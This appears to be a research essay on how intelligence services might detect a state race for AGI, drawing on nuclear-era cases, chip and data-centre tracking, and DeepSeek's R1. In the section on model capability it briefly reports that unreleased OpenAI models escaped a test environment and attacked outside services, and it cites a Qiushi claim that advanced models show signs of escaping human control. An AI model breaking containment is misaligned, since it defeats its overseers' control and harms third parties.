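In the late 1950s, analysts mostly erred by expecting too many countries to want the bomb. In 1957 and 1958 they made 32 predictions that a country would seek one, and 44 per cent were right. Belgium, Canada, Italy and Sweden were among the countries they repeatedly misjudged. For countries the agencies treated as intelligence targets, the average Brier score in those two years was 0.520, far worse than the 0.243 they would have got by always forecasting the average frequency. The average score for these countries improved to 0.065 from 1960 to 1966.

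The study attributes this improvement to learning from early failures. Its supplement tests several other explanations, including the first reconnaissance satellites, which arrived at about the right time but mainly photographed other countries. Pictures of India's reactors also did little to show whether India wanted a bomb. Learning is a reasonable explanation, though it is also the one that remains after the others are ruled out. Most of the countries concerned were American allies whose officials talked to American diplomats, so the results are weak evidence of how well analysts can judge a hostile government that hides its programme.

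Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and that collecting more information did not seem to make up for the complexity. They were also less accurate for programmes that relied on imports, which surprised him because foreign trade ought to be easier to trace. Strict international inspections improved the estimates even when inspectors visited only declared plants, because their presence made it harder to work in secret.

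Better estimates would not always have changed what governments did. A project by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, looked at past cases in which the United States might have acted against the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *Improving Role of Intel*, a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason it did not act.

### China's chip-making machines

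The most advanced computer chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of these machines, and the United States has worked to keep them out of China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) disclosed that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from engineers who had worked for Western companies.

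The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. Asia Times, summarising the report, says the builders finished it in early 2025 and that it could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. Ground News' *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* describes a six-year state effort under a Communist Party commission, in which about 100 recent graduates took apart components from old machines to learn how to copy them.

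China's leaders had said publicly for years that they wanted to make their own chips, but outsiders knew much less about how far the work had got. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said that China would need many years to build such a machine, when the prototype probably already existed. He may still be right about a machine that can produce chips reliably and in volume, which is far harder than producing the light. The prototype stayed out of the news for most of a year, but Western intelligence services may have known about it before Reuters published its report, since what they knew is not public.

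Reuters reported, citing a source, that by mid-2026 China had started producing its own immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light. The EUV machine was still years from production. Chinese chipmakers also kept buying heavily from ASML, which made about 16 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of the year. That suggests the domestic machines could not yet replace imported ones, although a government that expected tighter export controls would also buy what it could before they took effect.

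### What rivals saw, and when

Rivals usually noticed large installations, often years before a programme succeeded. They were much worse at telling what an installation was for when it could have a civilian use or used an unexpected method. They also misjudged priority and pace in both directions. The Soviet bomb came almost four years before the date Americans thought most probable, and the wave of Soviet missiles they expected around 1960 did not come. When photographs were not enough, analysts usually resolved the question with human sources or captured papers.

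No rival in these cases learned of the decision itself soon after leaders made it. Moscow came closest in 1941, but it learned of the research rather than of Roosevelt's order. Rivals took years to discover decisions not to race, because such decisions leave no installation to find and a small programme often continues. Inspectors or satellites can eventually establish that a large plant is missing, but this helps only if the programme would need one. An AI programme may be harder to rule out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with much of a physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips.

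In the table, "detection" means the point when the most concerned rival had good evidence, except for the Chinese machine, where it means publication.

| Programme | Decision | Detection | Success | What the rival saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Declined by June 1942 | January 1944 (Britain), November 1944 (US) | None | No large plant, then captured papers |
| American bomb | October 1941 | 1941–42 | July 1945 | The research, through spies and silent journals |
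| Soviet bomb | August 1945 | Parts of the effort from 1946, the test in September 1949 | August 1949 | Plants and materials, but not the pace |
| Chinese bomb | January 1955 | Plants by the early 1960s, the test site by August 1964 | October 1964 | Plants and test site, but not the type of bomb |
| Soviet missile build-up | Declined in 1958 | 1961 | None in that period | Few missiles in satellite photographs |
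| Soviet Moon landing | August 1964 | Launch complex by the mid-1960s | None | The plant, but not the aim of winning |
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1972 | Suspicion from the mid-1970s, scale in October 1989 | By the 1980s | Ambiguous plants and an accident, then a defector |
| Iraqi calutrons | After June 1981 | Spring and summer of 1991 | None | The equipment, after a war and a defection |
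| Iraqi crash programme | August–September 1990 | August 1995 | None | The plan, after another defection |
| Chinese EUV machine | About 2019 | December 2025 | Prototype in early 2025, no working chips reported | The prototype |

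## What a state decision to race for AGI would consist of

Only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb or a Moon rocket in the twentieth century, so evidence of large-scale work was also evidence of a government's decision. But American and Chinese companies already pursue AGI openly. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is about 2 per cent of American GDP, five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. Much of the money pays for data centres that serve ordinary customers, so an analyst could not infer from their construction that Washington had ordered anything.

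To race for AGI, a state's leaders would have to choose to get it as fast as possible and to give up other things for it, such as safety testing, export income or the use of scarce chips elsewhere in the economy. Wanting AGI or expecting the state's companies to build it would not be enough.

Leaders would also need some idea of what they were racing towards. A bomb test shows clearly whether the bomb works, but Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, thinks that AGI may not arrive at a single moment or in a way that outsiders can observe. Leaders might therefore order something more definite, such as building a model that beats the best American one, and a stolen copy of the order might not mention "AGI".

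### Four forms of the decision

Leaders could announce a national project with a budget and a target date. This would be more like Apollo than the Manhattan Project, to which it is often compared, because Roosevelt kept the Manhattan Project secret. Rivals would know that the project existed, but not how serious or advanced it was. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants facing a Chinese "moonshot" found that they had to judge whether the technical claims behind its timetable were true. A government may also announce more than it is doing, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about missiles.

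Of the forms a race could take, a secret state laboratory would most resemble the Manhattan Project. It would have an order, a budget and a group of people who knew about both, so a spy could steal evidence of it. But while the American government could recruit the best physicists from universities in 1942, many of the people who know how to train the most capable models now work for companies that rivals follow closely. Unless those companies handed over their models and staff, a state laboratory would start well behind them. A secret laboratory makes most sense for a state that has weak AI companies or wants something its companies refuse to build.

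Officials could instead quietly direct private companies by telling them what to build and supplying chips, electricity and money. The nearest recent precedent is Huawei's role in China's effort to build EUV machines. The Manhattan Project also relied on private firms, but DuPont, which built its plutonium plants, would not have made plutonium without a government contract. An AI company would be training large models both before and after its instructions arrived, so a rival could detect this kind of race only by learning of the instructions or noticing that the company had begun to act against its commercial interests.

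Finally, a state could drift into racing without ever making a single decision to race. Suppose a government guarantees loans for a company's power stations. A year later it restricts chip exports to slow a rival, then posts guards at the company's laboratories after a theft, and then waives a safety test because the rival's latest model is nearly as good. Each step has its own justification, and the officials who approve one may know little about the others. The complete American oil embargo of 1941 came about similarly, without an order from Roosevelt. Of the forms a decision to race could take, drift is the least like the Manhattan Project, and even a spy in the leader's office might have no decision to report. The exercise in *Infinite Potential* included a plausible step of this kind, in which a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and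 asked for direct government support.

### What Washington has decided

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this as one of a growing number of calls for government involvement in private laboratories, and argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories. If so, Beijing might learn of an American decision to race from inside the companies carrying it out.

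The commission has no power to start a programme, and the Trump administration has so far mostly relied on the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The same day, the White House obtained a voluntary safety agreement from leading technology companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that six companies had until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

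Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A foreign analyst who searched American government documents for the word would find a sudden increase that autumn, which would reflect only a change of vocabulary, much as the apparent rise in activity at Iraqi sites may have reflected more frequent photography. The analyst would also find an accord between the president and the country's largest AI companies, and might conclude from the two that Washington had launched a national project to build superintelligence.

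Accounts of the order already conflict. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that regulators had 60 days to write a statutory definition of the new term, but *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, found that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The two governments also described their discussion of the term differently. CBS News reported that, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation".

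Trump's own remarks are better evidence of what he wants. In September he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026), and he refused to put "brakes" on development. He seems to have settled on staying ahead of China and letting American companies move quickly. There is no public evidence that he has ordered a crash programme, so drift describes the American position better than the other three forms.

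The distinction between a government that directs AI companies and one that merely declines to slow them down may not reassure Beijing, which faces much the same competition either way. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports, which Chinese officials could reasonably see as an early move in a race.

### What is visible in China

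The Chinese government's public plans for AI mostly concern its practical use. On 3 November 2026 the state planning commission said that practical applications should drive technical innovation during the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030. The first priorities include mining, work at height and disaster rescue. Xinhua's *11月全球AI发展盘点* (2026) ("A review of global AI in November") also reports that ministries had chosen 34 more factories as models for the rest of industry, and that these factories had developed over 1,000 AI agents.

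That June, Yang Jianlei explained the reasoning in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), an article in a Communist Party theory journal. He described AI as a tool of production, not an independent mind. In his view, China's advantages included electricity, a complete industrial base and a political system that can concentrate resources, while its main technical weakness was dependence on foreign chips for training. He hoped demand from Chinese industry would free the country from the Western habit of piling up computing power.

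The heads of Chinese AI companies sound more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI as capable as people but not AI far beyond them, which would make Alibaba's chief executive an exception.

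In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy whom jacquesthibs cites, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges face the global governance of AI"), and added that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control. However, the November article did not call for slowing down, and a July commentary on the same website had said that the danger called for better governance, not a refusal to develop AI.

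The article suggests that some people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously. It is much weaker evidence of what the leaders will do, because a government that believed in an intelligence explosion would have more reason both to reach one first and to agree on limits with its rivals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen a few days after the *Qiushi* article. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Either government could keep that promise and still race for AGI, because the promise does not limit which AI systems anyone may train.

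### Three readings of Beijing's aims

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), by the China specialist Matthew Johnson, makes the strongest case that Beijing is racing. Johnson points to a state-backed institute for general AI founded in Beijing in 2020, a 2023 city plan for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Xi's demand in April 2025 that China win the advantage in AI. In his account, the state builds computing centres, pays for research, sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products, which would amount to quietly directing private companies on a national scale.

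Johnson's evidence is good on the institute and local governments, but thinner on national leaders. Some of it depends on how the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is translated, because it can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry called for "general large models and industry-specific large models", which most naturally meant models for many uses and models for one industry. Johnson took the meeting as a sign that Beijing had built AGI into its industrial strategy. He also argues that deployment and frontier research support each other, so evidence of deployment does not count against a race. That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to disprove with anything Beijing is likely to publish.

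In *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Chinese developers are competing mostly on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products rather than racing for AGI, partly because of government policy and partly because of the limits they face. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, similarly count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to use AI across the economy and another to shape the technology that the rest of the world adopts. According to an article in The Wire China, China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and most of their influential advisers doubt it is imminent.

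This reading fits the published plans best, but the evidence about efficiency does little to support it. Chan testified to Congress that DeepSeek and Moonshot had redesigned their models to need less computing power. A laboratory short of chips would do the same if it were racing for AGI, probably more urgently. The gap in spending is ambiguous for the same reason. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, but Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips, so the gap partly reflects which chips they can buy.

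Beijing may also be undecided. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay reposted by Kritik Bakis, argues that whether China races or holds back depends partly on how its leaders judge the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes an account of the national legislature in which some delegates cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but most saw AGI as a distant goal a year later. Legislators do not make these decisions in China, so their change of mind is only a rough guide to what the leadership thinks. By August 2026, Stokes judged that AGI was rising among Beijing's priorities but was not yet the main one.

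The last two readings are compatible, and together seem the most likely. Beijing has clearly chosen to spread AI through its economy, and it may have left open whether to make a much larger and riskier effort to reach AGI first. But the public evidence would look much the same if a few leaders had approved a secret laboratory last year.

### Where each reading may borrow its assumptions

Americans who think China is racing may be assuming that its leaders share their beliefs about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas spread among American officials after ChatGPT's release: that AGI is near, that progress will then become very fast, and that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. A government that accepted all three would have good reason to race. Analysts need separate evidence that Xi accepts them, and so far there is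 little.

The belief that China is running races other than the one for AGI can involve a different kind of mirror imaging, which is to assume that China's leaders will do what looks sensible to an outsider. Concentrating on using AI in factories is sensible for a country with plenty of factories and too few chips. But Hornbeck also thought in 1941 that a weaker Japan would be sensible enough to avoid a war with the United States. If Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind in AGI would be as disastrous as Japan's leaders thought a settlement with the United States would be, their shortage of chips could become a reason to gamble.

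Western analysts who think Beijing is undecided may be projecting the confusion of their own governments, whose AI policies change with elections, lawsuits and lobbying. The opposite mistake is to assume that every city plan and company speech in China carries out an order from the Party's leaders. Chinese analysts could make a related mistake by assuming that American companies would not spend so much on AGI unless their government had told them to.

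### Evidence that would separate them

More speeches or factory statistics would help very little, because all three readings predict them. The most useful evidence would come from cases where Beijing must choose between its goals. Advanced chips are one example, since a chip training a new model cannot at the same time run an existing one for a hospital or a steelworks.

| What analysts would need to learn | If Beijing is racing for AGI | If it is running other races | If it has not decided |
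|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the best chips when there are too few | The laboratories training the most advanced models | Companies and agencies putting AI to use | It varies, and officials keep appealing to their superiors |
| What officials must achieve to earn promotion | More capable models | Wider use of AI | Both, with no clear order of priority |
| How leaders react when a leading laboratory falls behind | They take resources from other programmes | They accept the delay | They ask for a review |
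| What secret papers assume about AGI | It is near and the first to get it will dominate | It is distant, or its benefits will spread gradually | Advisers disagree and leaders have not chosen between them |

Most of this evidence is inside the Chinese government and its companies. Secret papers would be the most valuable, particularly if they recorded an argument about costs, since leaders who approve a race after hearing what it would require have probably made up their minds.

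Drift would be the hardest case to classify. Chinese laboratories could be getting the best chips because a dozen officials had each approved a reasonable request, while the leaders' own papers still described the question of whether to race as open. An analyst who relied on those papers would report that China was undecided, while one who tracked where the chips went would report that it was racing. The second report would be the more useful warning, because a rival has to respond to what China is building whether or not Xi has chosen to race.

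## Observable signs of a race for AGI

Documents recording a leader's reasons for racing would settle most arguments about his intentions, but an intelligence service may never obtain them. It has to start with what it can see or count, such as chips, buildings, research papers and AI models. Most of these would increase even without an order to race, because commercial growth is already fast. *AI data centers*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If a rival's largest data centre doubles in size within a year, commercial growth alone may explain it.

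### Chips and their supply

Advanced AI chips are easier to trace than uranium was in the 1940s because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Researchers use company accounts, reports of large purchases and customs records to estimate who has the chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, can be traced through public sources to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million in China and 3.4 million that belong to smaller or unknown owners. These figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which groups all companies based in China into a single category. The count gives a rough idea of China's computing power, but it would not show chips moving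 from ordinary businesses to one laboratory, which would be much better evidence of a race.

Ownership also doesn't show who uses a chip. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of theirs from cloud companies, and Chinese companies can rent abroad too. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers have a reasonably good idea of the physical chips China makes and buys, but don't know how much computing power it rents. Epoch AI began publishing estimates of who uses the chips only in September 2026. The estimates cover five leading developers and aim to separate research and training from running models for users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A comparable estimate for Chinese laboratories would be very useful to a warning analyst.

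Supply figures can help set an upper limit on a rival's chip output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei illegally imported ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Memory is also an early sign, since a company needs it before it can finish chips and fill a data centre with them. But China would want more memory whether it was racing for AGI or only trying to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

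### Data centres and electricity

Researchers find data centres through news reports, building permits, company statements and satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Photographs taken months apart show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs, so researchers can get a year or more of notice of a large site.

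Koopmanschap and Barten say that 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips are at catalogued sites. That figure seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered only 13 American sites in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage roughly tripled in a year largely because researchers looked at more places. Most of the sites are still in the United States, where local governments publish many of the permits, so Epoch AI probably covers a smaller share of China's capacity.

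According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The figure is based on a single test, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

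The largest AI data centres are well above the threshold, and a study of one of China's biggest shows how much analysts can learn from photographs. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They worked in steps:

- They compared nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. The northern ones had few cooling towers, so they probably did not hold powerful AI chips.
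- They identified the cooling units on the four remaining buildings and estimated how much heat the units could remove. This implied 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
- They looked for signs of use. One photograph seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant they were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
- They used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips would have been available when each building opened, and arrived at about 113,000.

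Horinger's estimated computing power is equivalent to that of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger would be far behind Colossus 2 even at the upper end of the interval, so the comparison is fairly secure. National totals are less certain. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from its world total, twelve times Horinger's computing capacity, because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, according to its *Changelog*.

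The photographs could not show what Huawei's customers were doing with the chips. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many customers, and its servers are suited to both training and running large models. A laboratory racing for AGI would need much the same cooling towers as a cloud company selling chatbots.

China publicizes this growth. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a report by the state news agency, celebrated a near-quadrupling of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity in under two years. In August, Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) announced the opening of a campus there with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. The publicity fits a policy of attracting investment to a region with cheap land and power. One would also expect it from a government that was racing for AGI and saw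 no reason to hide it.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a group of 16 H100 chips with its cooling draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. In the simplest case, a utility could identify such a site by its high power use around the clock, since most businesses use much less at night. Of 796 larger buildings in one set of measurements, only six had nearly constant demand. Utilities already do similar work. British Columbia's power company compared readings from different points on its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent.

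Parshall's results are for the American grid and depend on data from inside it. A government checking its own territory, or inspectors admitted by both sides, could use them, but a foreign intelligence service would seldom have the data. Steady demand is also not enough to identify an AI laboratory, since aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines run day and night too.

### Researchers, papers and secrecy

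A laboratory needs staff before its largest computers, so staffing changes can be an early sign. Analysts can track researchers through paper affiliations, e-mail addresses and conference programmes. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, used all three to build a database for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Their list of possible indicators includes gatherings of well-known researchers, specialists arriving from abroad, and the "disappearance" of important people or lines of work.

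Companies often hire each other's researchers, so ordinary job changes are weak evidence of a race. It would be much more surprising if leading researchers left several competing companies within a few months for one state institute, especially if the institute paid them less. This kind of movement is hard to fake because a company would not willingly give up its best staff to a project it could not profit from.

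The kind of silence that alerted Flyorov to the Allied bomb research is a poor indicator for AI, because companies now routinely keep secrets from their competitors. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40 per cent of top models. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, has reportedly trained models on Huawei chips but has not disclosed this in the models' documentation.

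Publication can also fall because a project has ended. Work on AGI at Xiamen University dipped after the university's "artificial brain" project closed in 2011, though Hannas and colleagues found that it later recovered. It would be a more telling sign if several Chinese laboratories that now publish their models and methods stopped at about the same time, without any obvious commercial reason.

Researchers' publications can show what interests them. CSET examined Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022, found substantial work on technologies that might lead to AGI, and concluded that China's claims to be pursuing it were genuine. This is good evidence about the scientists but weaker evidence about China's leaders, who can fund a research field for years without prioritizing it.

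Tighter security is similarly ambiguous. New guards, travel restrictions and background checks might protect a state project, but any company with a valuable model has reason to fear theft. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended that US agencies draw up guidelines for protecting models and test them in a government facility. If the government followed this advice, a foreign analyst might see American laboratories adopting military-style precautions and conclude that the government had taken them over. Security rules are better evidence when the state imposes them on several companies at once and those companies lose sales or staff as a result.

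### Budgets and chains of command

Analysts can infer little from total spending on AI because it is so large and so commercial. They can learn more from how a government makes decisions. If one official had the power to move chips, engineers and electricity between companies, that would be hard to explain as industrial policy, particularly if the official reported directly to the head of state. China's effort to build its own EUV machines had something like this arrangement. A government that decides to race has to create such a post soon afterward, because someone has to carry out the decision, but a state that drifts into racing may never create one.

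Outsiders look for these arrangements in appointments, procurement notices and published grants, but can easily miss them. Hannas and colleagues describe how they overlooked Wuhan's rise as a centre for advanced AI. In 2020 they added up state grants for brain-related AI research, which averaged about $118,000 in 2018. They excluded as an outlier a grant of more than $10 million to a professor at a Wuhan university for mapping whole brains. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in the city in May 2021, which was no secret, because nobody was looking at Wuhan.

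### What the models can do

Anyone can test a released model, and Chinese companies have published many of theirs for download. This makes capability the easiest of these signs to measure, but it becomes visible only after the developers have assembled the chips and staff and finished the training. It is also a poor measure of effort, since a company can improve its models through better methods as well as more computing power.

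A state racing for AGI might keep its best models to itself, as American companies already do for a time. Outsiders can still learn about such models through accidents. In July 2026, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Like the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, the accident gave outsiders a clue to hidden work. It showed that a company had powerful unreleased models, but not that anyone in Washington had ordered them.

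The ratings in this table are judgements. Nobody has a set of confirmed state races for AGI to test them on.

| Indicator | How outsiders observe it | When it appears | How well it separates a race from commercial growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, memory and equipment supply | Customs data, company accounts, analysts' estimates | Early, before new data centres fill up | Poorly, but it limits how large a race could be |
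| Who gets scarce chips | Human sources, leaked papers, estimates of use | Before or during a large training run | Well, if laboratories gain at the expense of paying customers |
| Data centres and power | Satellite photographs, permits, grid data | Often a year or more before full operation | Poorly |
| Movement of researchers | Affiliations, conference programmes, job changes | Early | Fairly well, if rivals' best staff join one state project |
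| Falling publication | Journals, model documentation | Early, though it takes months to notice | Poorly, unless many laboratories stop together |
| Tighter security | Travel rules, guarded sites, staff accounts | At any stage | Poorly, unless the state imposes it at a cost to companies |
| Budgets and chains of command | Appointments, grants, human sources | Soon after a decision, if there is one | Well, if one official can overrule the companies |
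| Model capability | Tests of released models, accidents | Late | Poorly |

The two signs rated "well" are also among the hardest to see from outside. A satellite can photograph a building that holds 100,000 chips, but an analyst usually needs a document or a human source to learn who decided what to use them for.

### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

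Physical indicators had given little hint of how close DeepSeek's R1 would come to American models. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, those chips would have drawn about 2 megawatts, a fifth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. DeepSeek had more chips than that, but even a perfect count would have been misleading, because many Americans assumed that Chinese laboratories' shortage of advanced chips would keep their models further behind.

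Publications and model tests were much better indicators of DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and released V3 in December with a detailed technical report, which put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Specialists who read the papers and tried the models were much less surprised than investors and politicians, so the failure was largely in taking in information that was already public.

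That month, CSET's China specialists published *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), on Chinese doubts that such models would lead to general AI. The doubts were real, but they were a poor guide to what a private company in Hangzhou could do with a large language model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had openly told interviewers since 2023 that the company was aiming for AGI. Its R1 model was surprising for its capability, particularly given DeepSeek's limited hardware. But it was little evidence of the Chinese state's intentions, since DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund and didn't need an order from Beijing to build it. Americans who took R1 as proof of a national race were inferring from the company's success that the government had decided to pursue one.

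The release was also weak evidence that China had caught up in resources. That spring, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, while the United States would keep far more computing power and better chips. An analyst who compared only their models would therefore have thought the two countries nearly equal.

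### Who keeps watch

In their 2022 report, Hannas and colleagues proposed a permanent "watchboard" for China's progress towards general AI. Software would search Chinese papers and news for 100 to 200 terms and names, then alert analysts who could read the originals. They proposed a staff of about eleven, most of them proficient in Chinese. By their account, China had run a similar system since 1958, with some 100,000 people, aimed mainly at the United States.

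One of their reasons was to prevent an American overreaction. They feared that commentators would believe Chinese boasts and persuade Washington to start an unnecessary crash programme, and they cited the missile gap as a precedent. They also complained that no intelligence agency was suited to run the system and that nobody wanted to pay for a new one.

The report's indicators now look partly dated. It came out four months before ChatGPT and covered brain research and brain-computer interfaces about as much as machine learning. One indicator was a rise in the breeding of laboratory monkeys. Analysts using a watchboard built closely around that list might have looked in the wrong places in 2024. Any list of steps towards a technology that nobody has yet built carries this risk.

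The US government has since given parts of the job to several bodies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose duties include assessing foreign AI systems. CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models that autumn. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and CAISI, among others, to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. That December Congress told the Pentagon to form a committee to study the future of AI, including AGI, and adversaries' progress.

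Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. IFP evidently thought it was not enough. Its 2026 report urged Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and the intelligence agencies to improve their collection on foreign AI and find ways to monitor computing power without the other country's help. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* could only express hope that the government secretly maintained a credible estimate. Epoch AI, a private group that uses commercial photographs, publishes some of the most detailed unclassified figures.

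All of these bodies can measure models and buildings more easily than they can find out what a rival's leaders want. Human sources are still hard to replace for that, as they were for the Soviet biological weapons programme. A 2026 leak from DeepSeek shows some of what an insider can add. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes a transcript in which Liang discussed the company's computing resources, how it trained its models and how well Huawei's systems worked. Tech Buzz China still had to check his technical claims against public evidence, because an insider can be wrong or have reasons to exaggerate.

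The CIA may not be ready to collect such information. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, former case officer Mulligan (2026) argues that the agency's system for telling officers abroad what to look for is too slow for AI. An officer who hears a contact mention extreme ultraviolet lithography may not report it because they don't realise it matters. Goudsmit had made nearly the same complaint about spies and physics. Mulligan wants every case officer to have basic training in AI, and he expects some of the best sources to be researchers who are uneasy about their own work. He thinks many of them would care more about whether anyone builds the technology safely than about which country wins.

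## How much warning time a race for AGI would give

Signs of a race help only if they appear while a rival can still do something about it. Suppose a state decides to race and some months later has a lead in AI that no other state can undo, which can be called a decisive capability. Its rivals use up part of that interval before they detect the race. They use up more while their agencies and leaders agree on what the evidence means, and more again while their response takes effect. The remainder is the warning time:

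warning time = months from decision to decisive capability − months to detect − months to agree − months to respond

A negative result means that the response comes too late, however good the intelligence was.

An AI system might not give any state such a lead, since rivals might catch up within months or the benefits might spread slowly. But leaders who fear a decisive capability are the most likely to act on a warning, so the calculation assumes they are right.

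### Two races, in months

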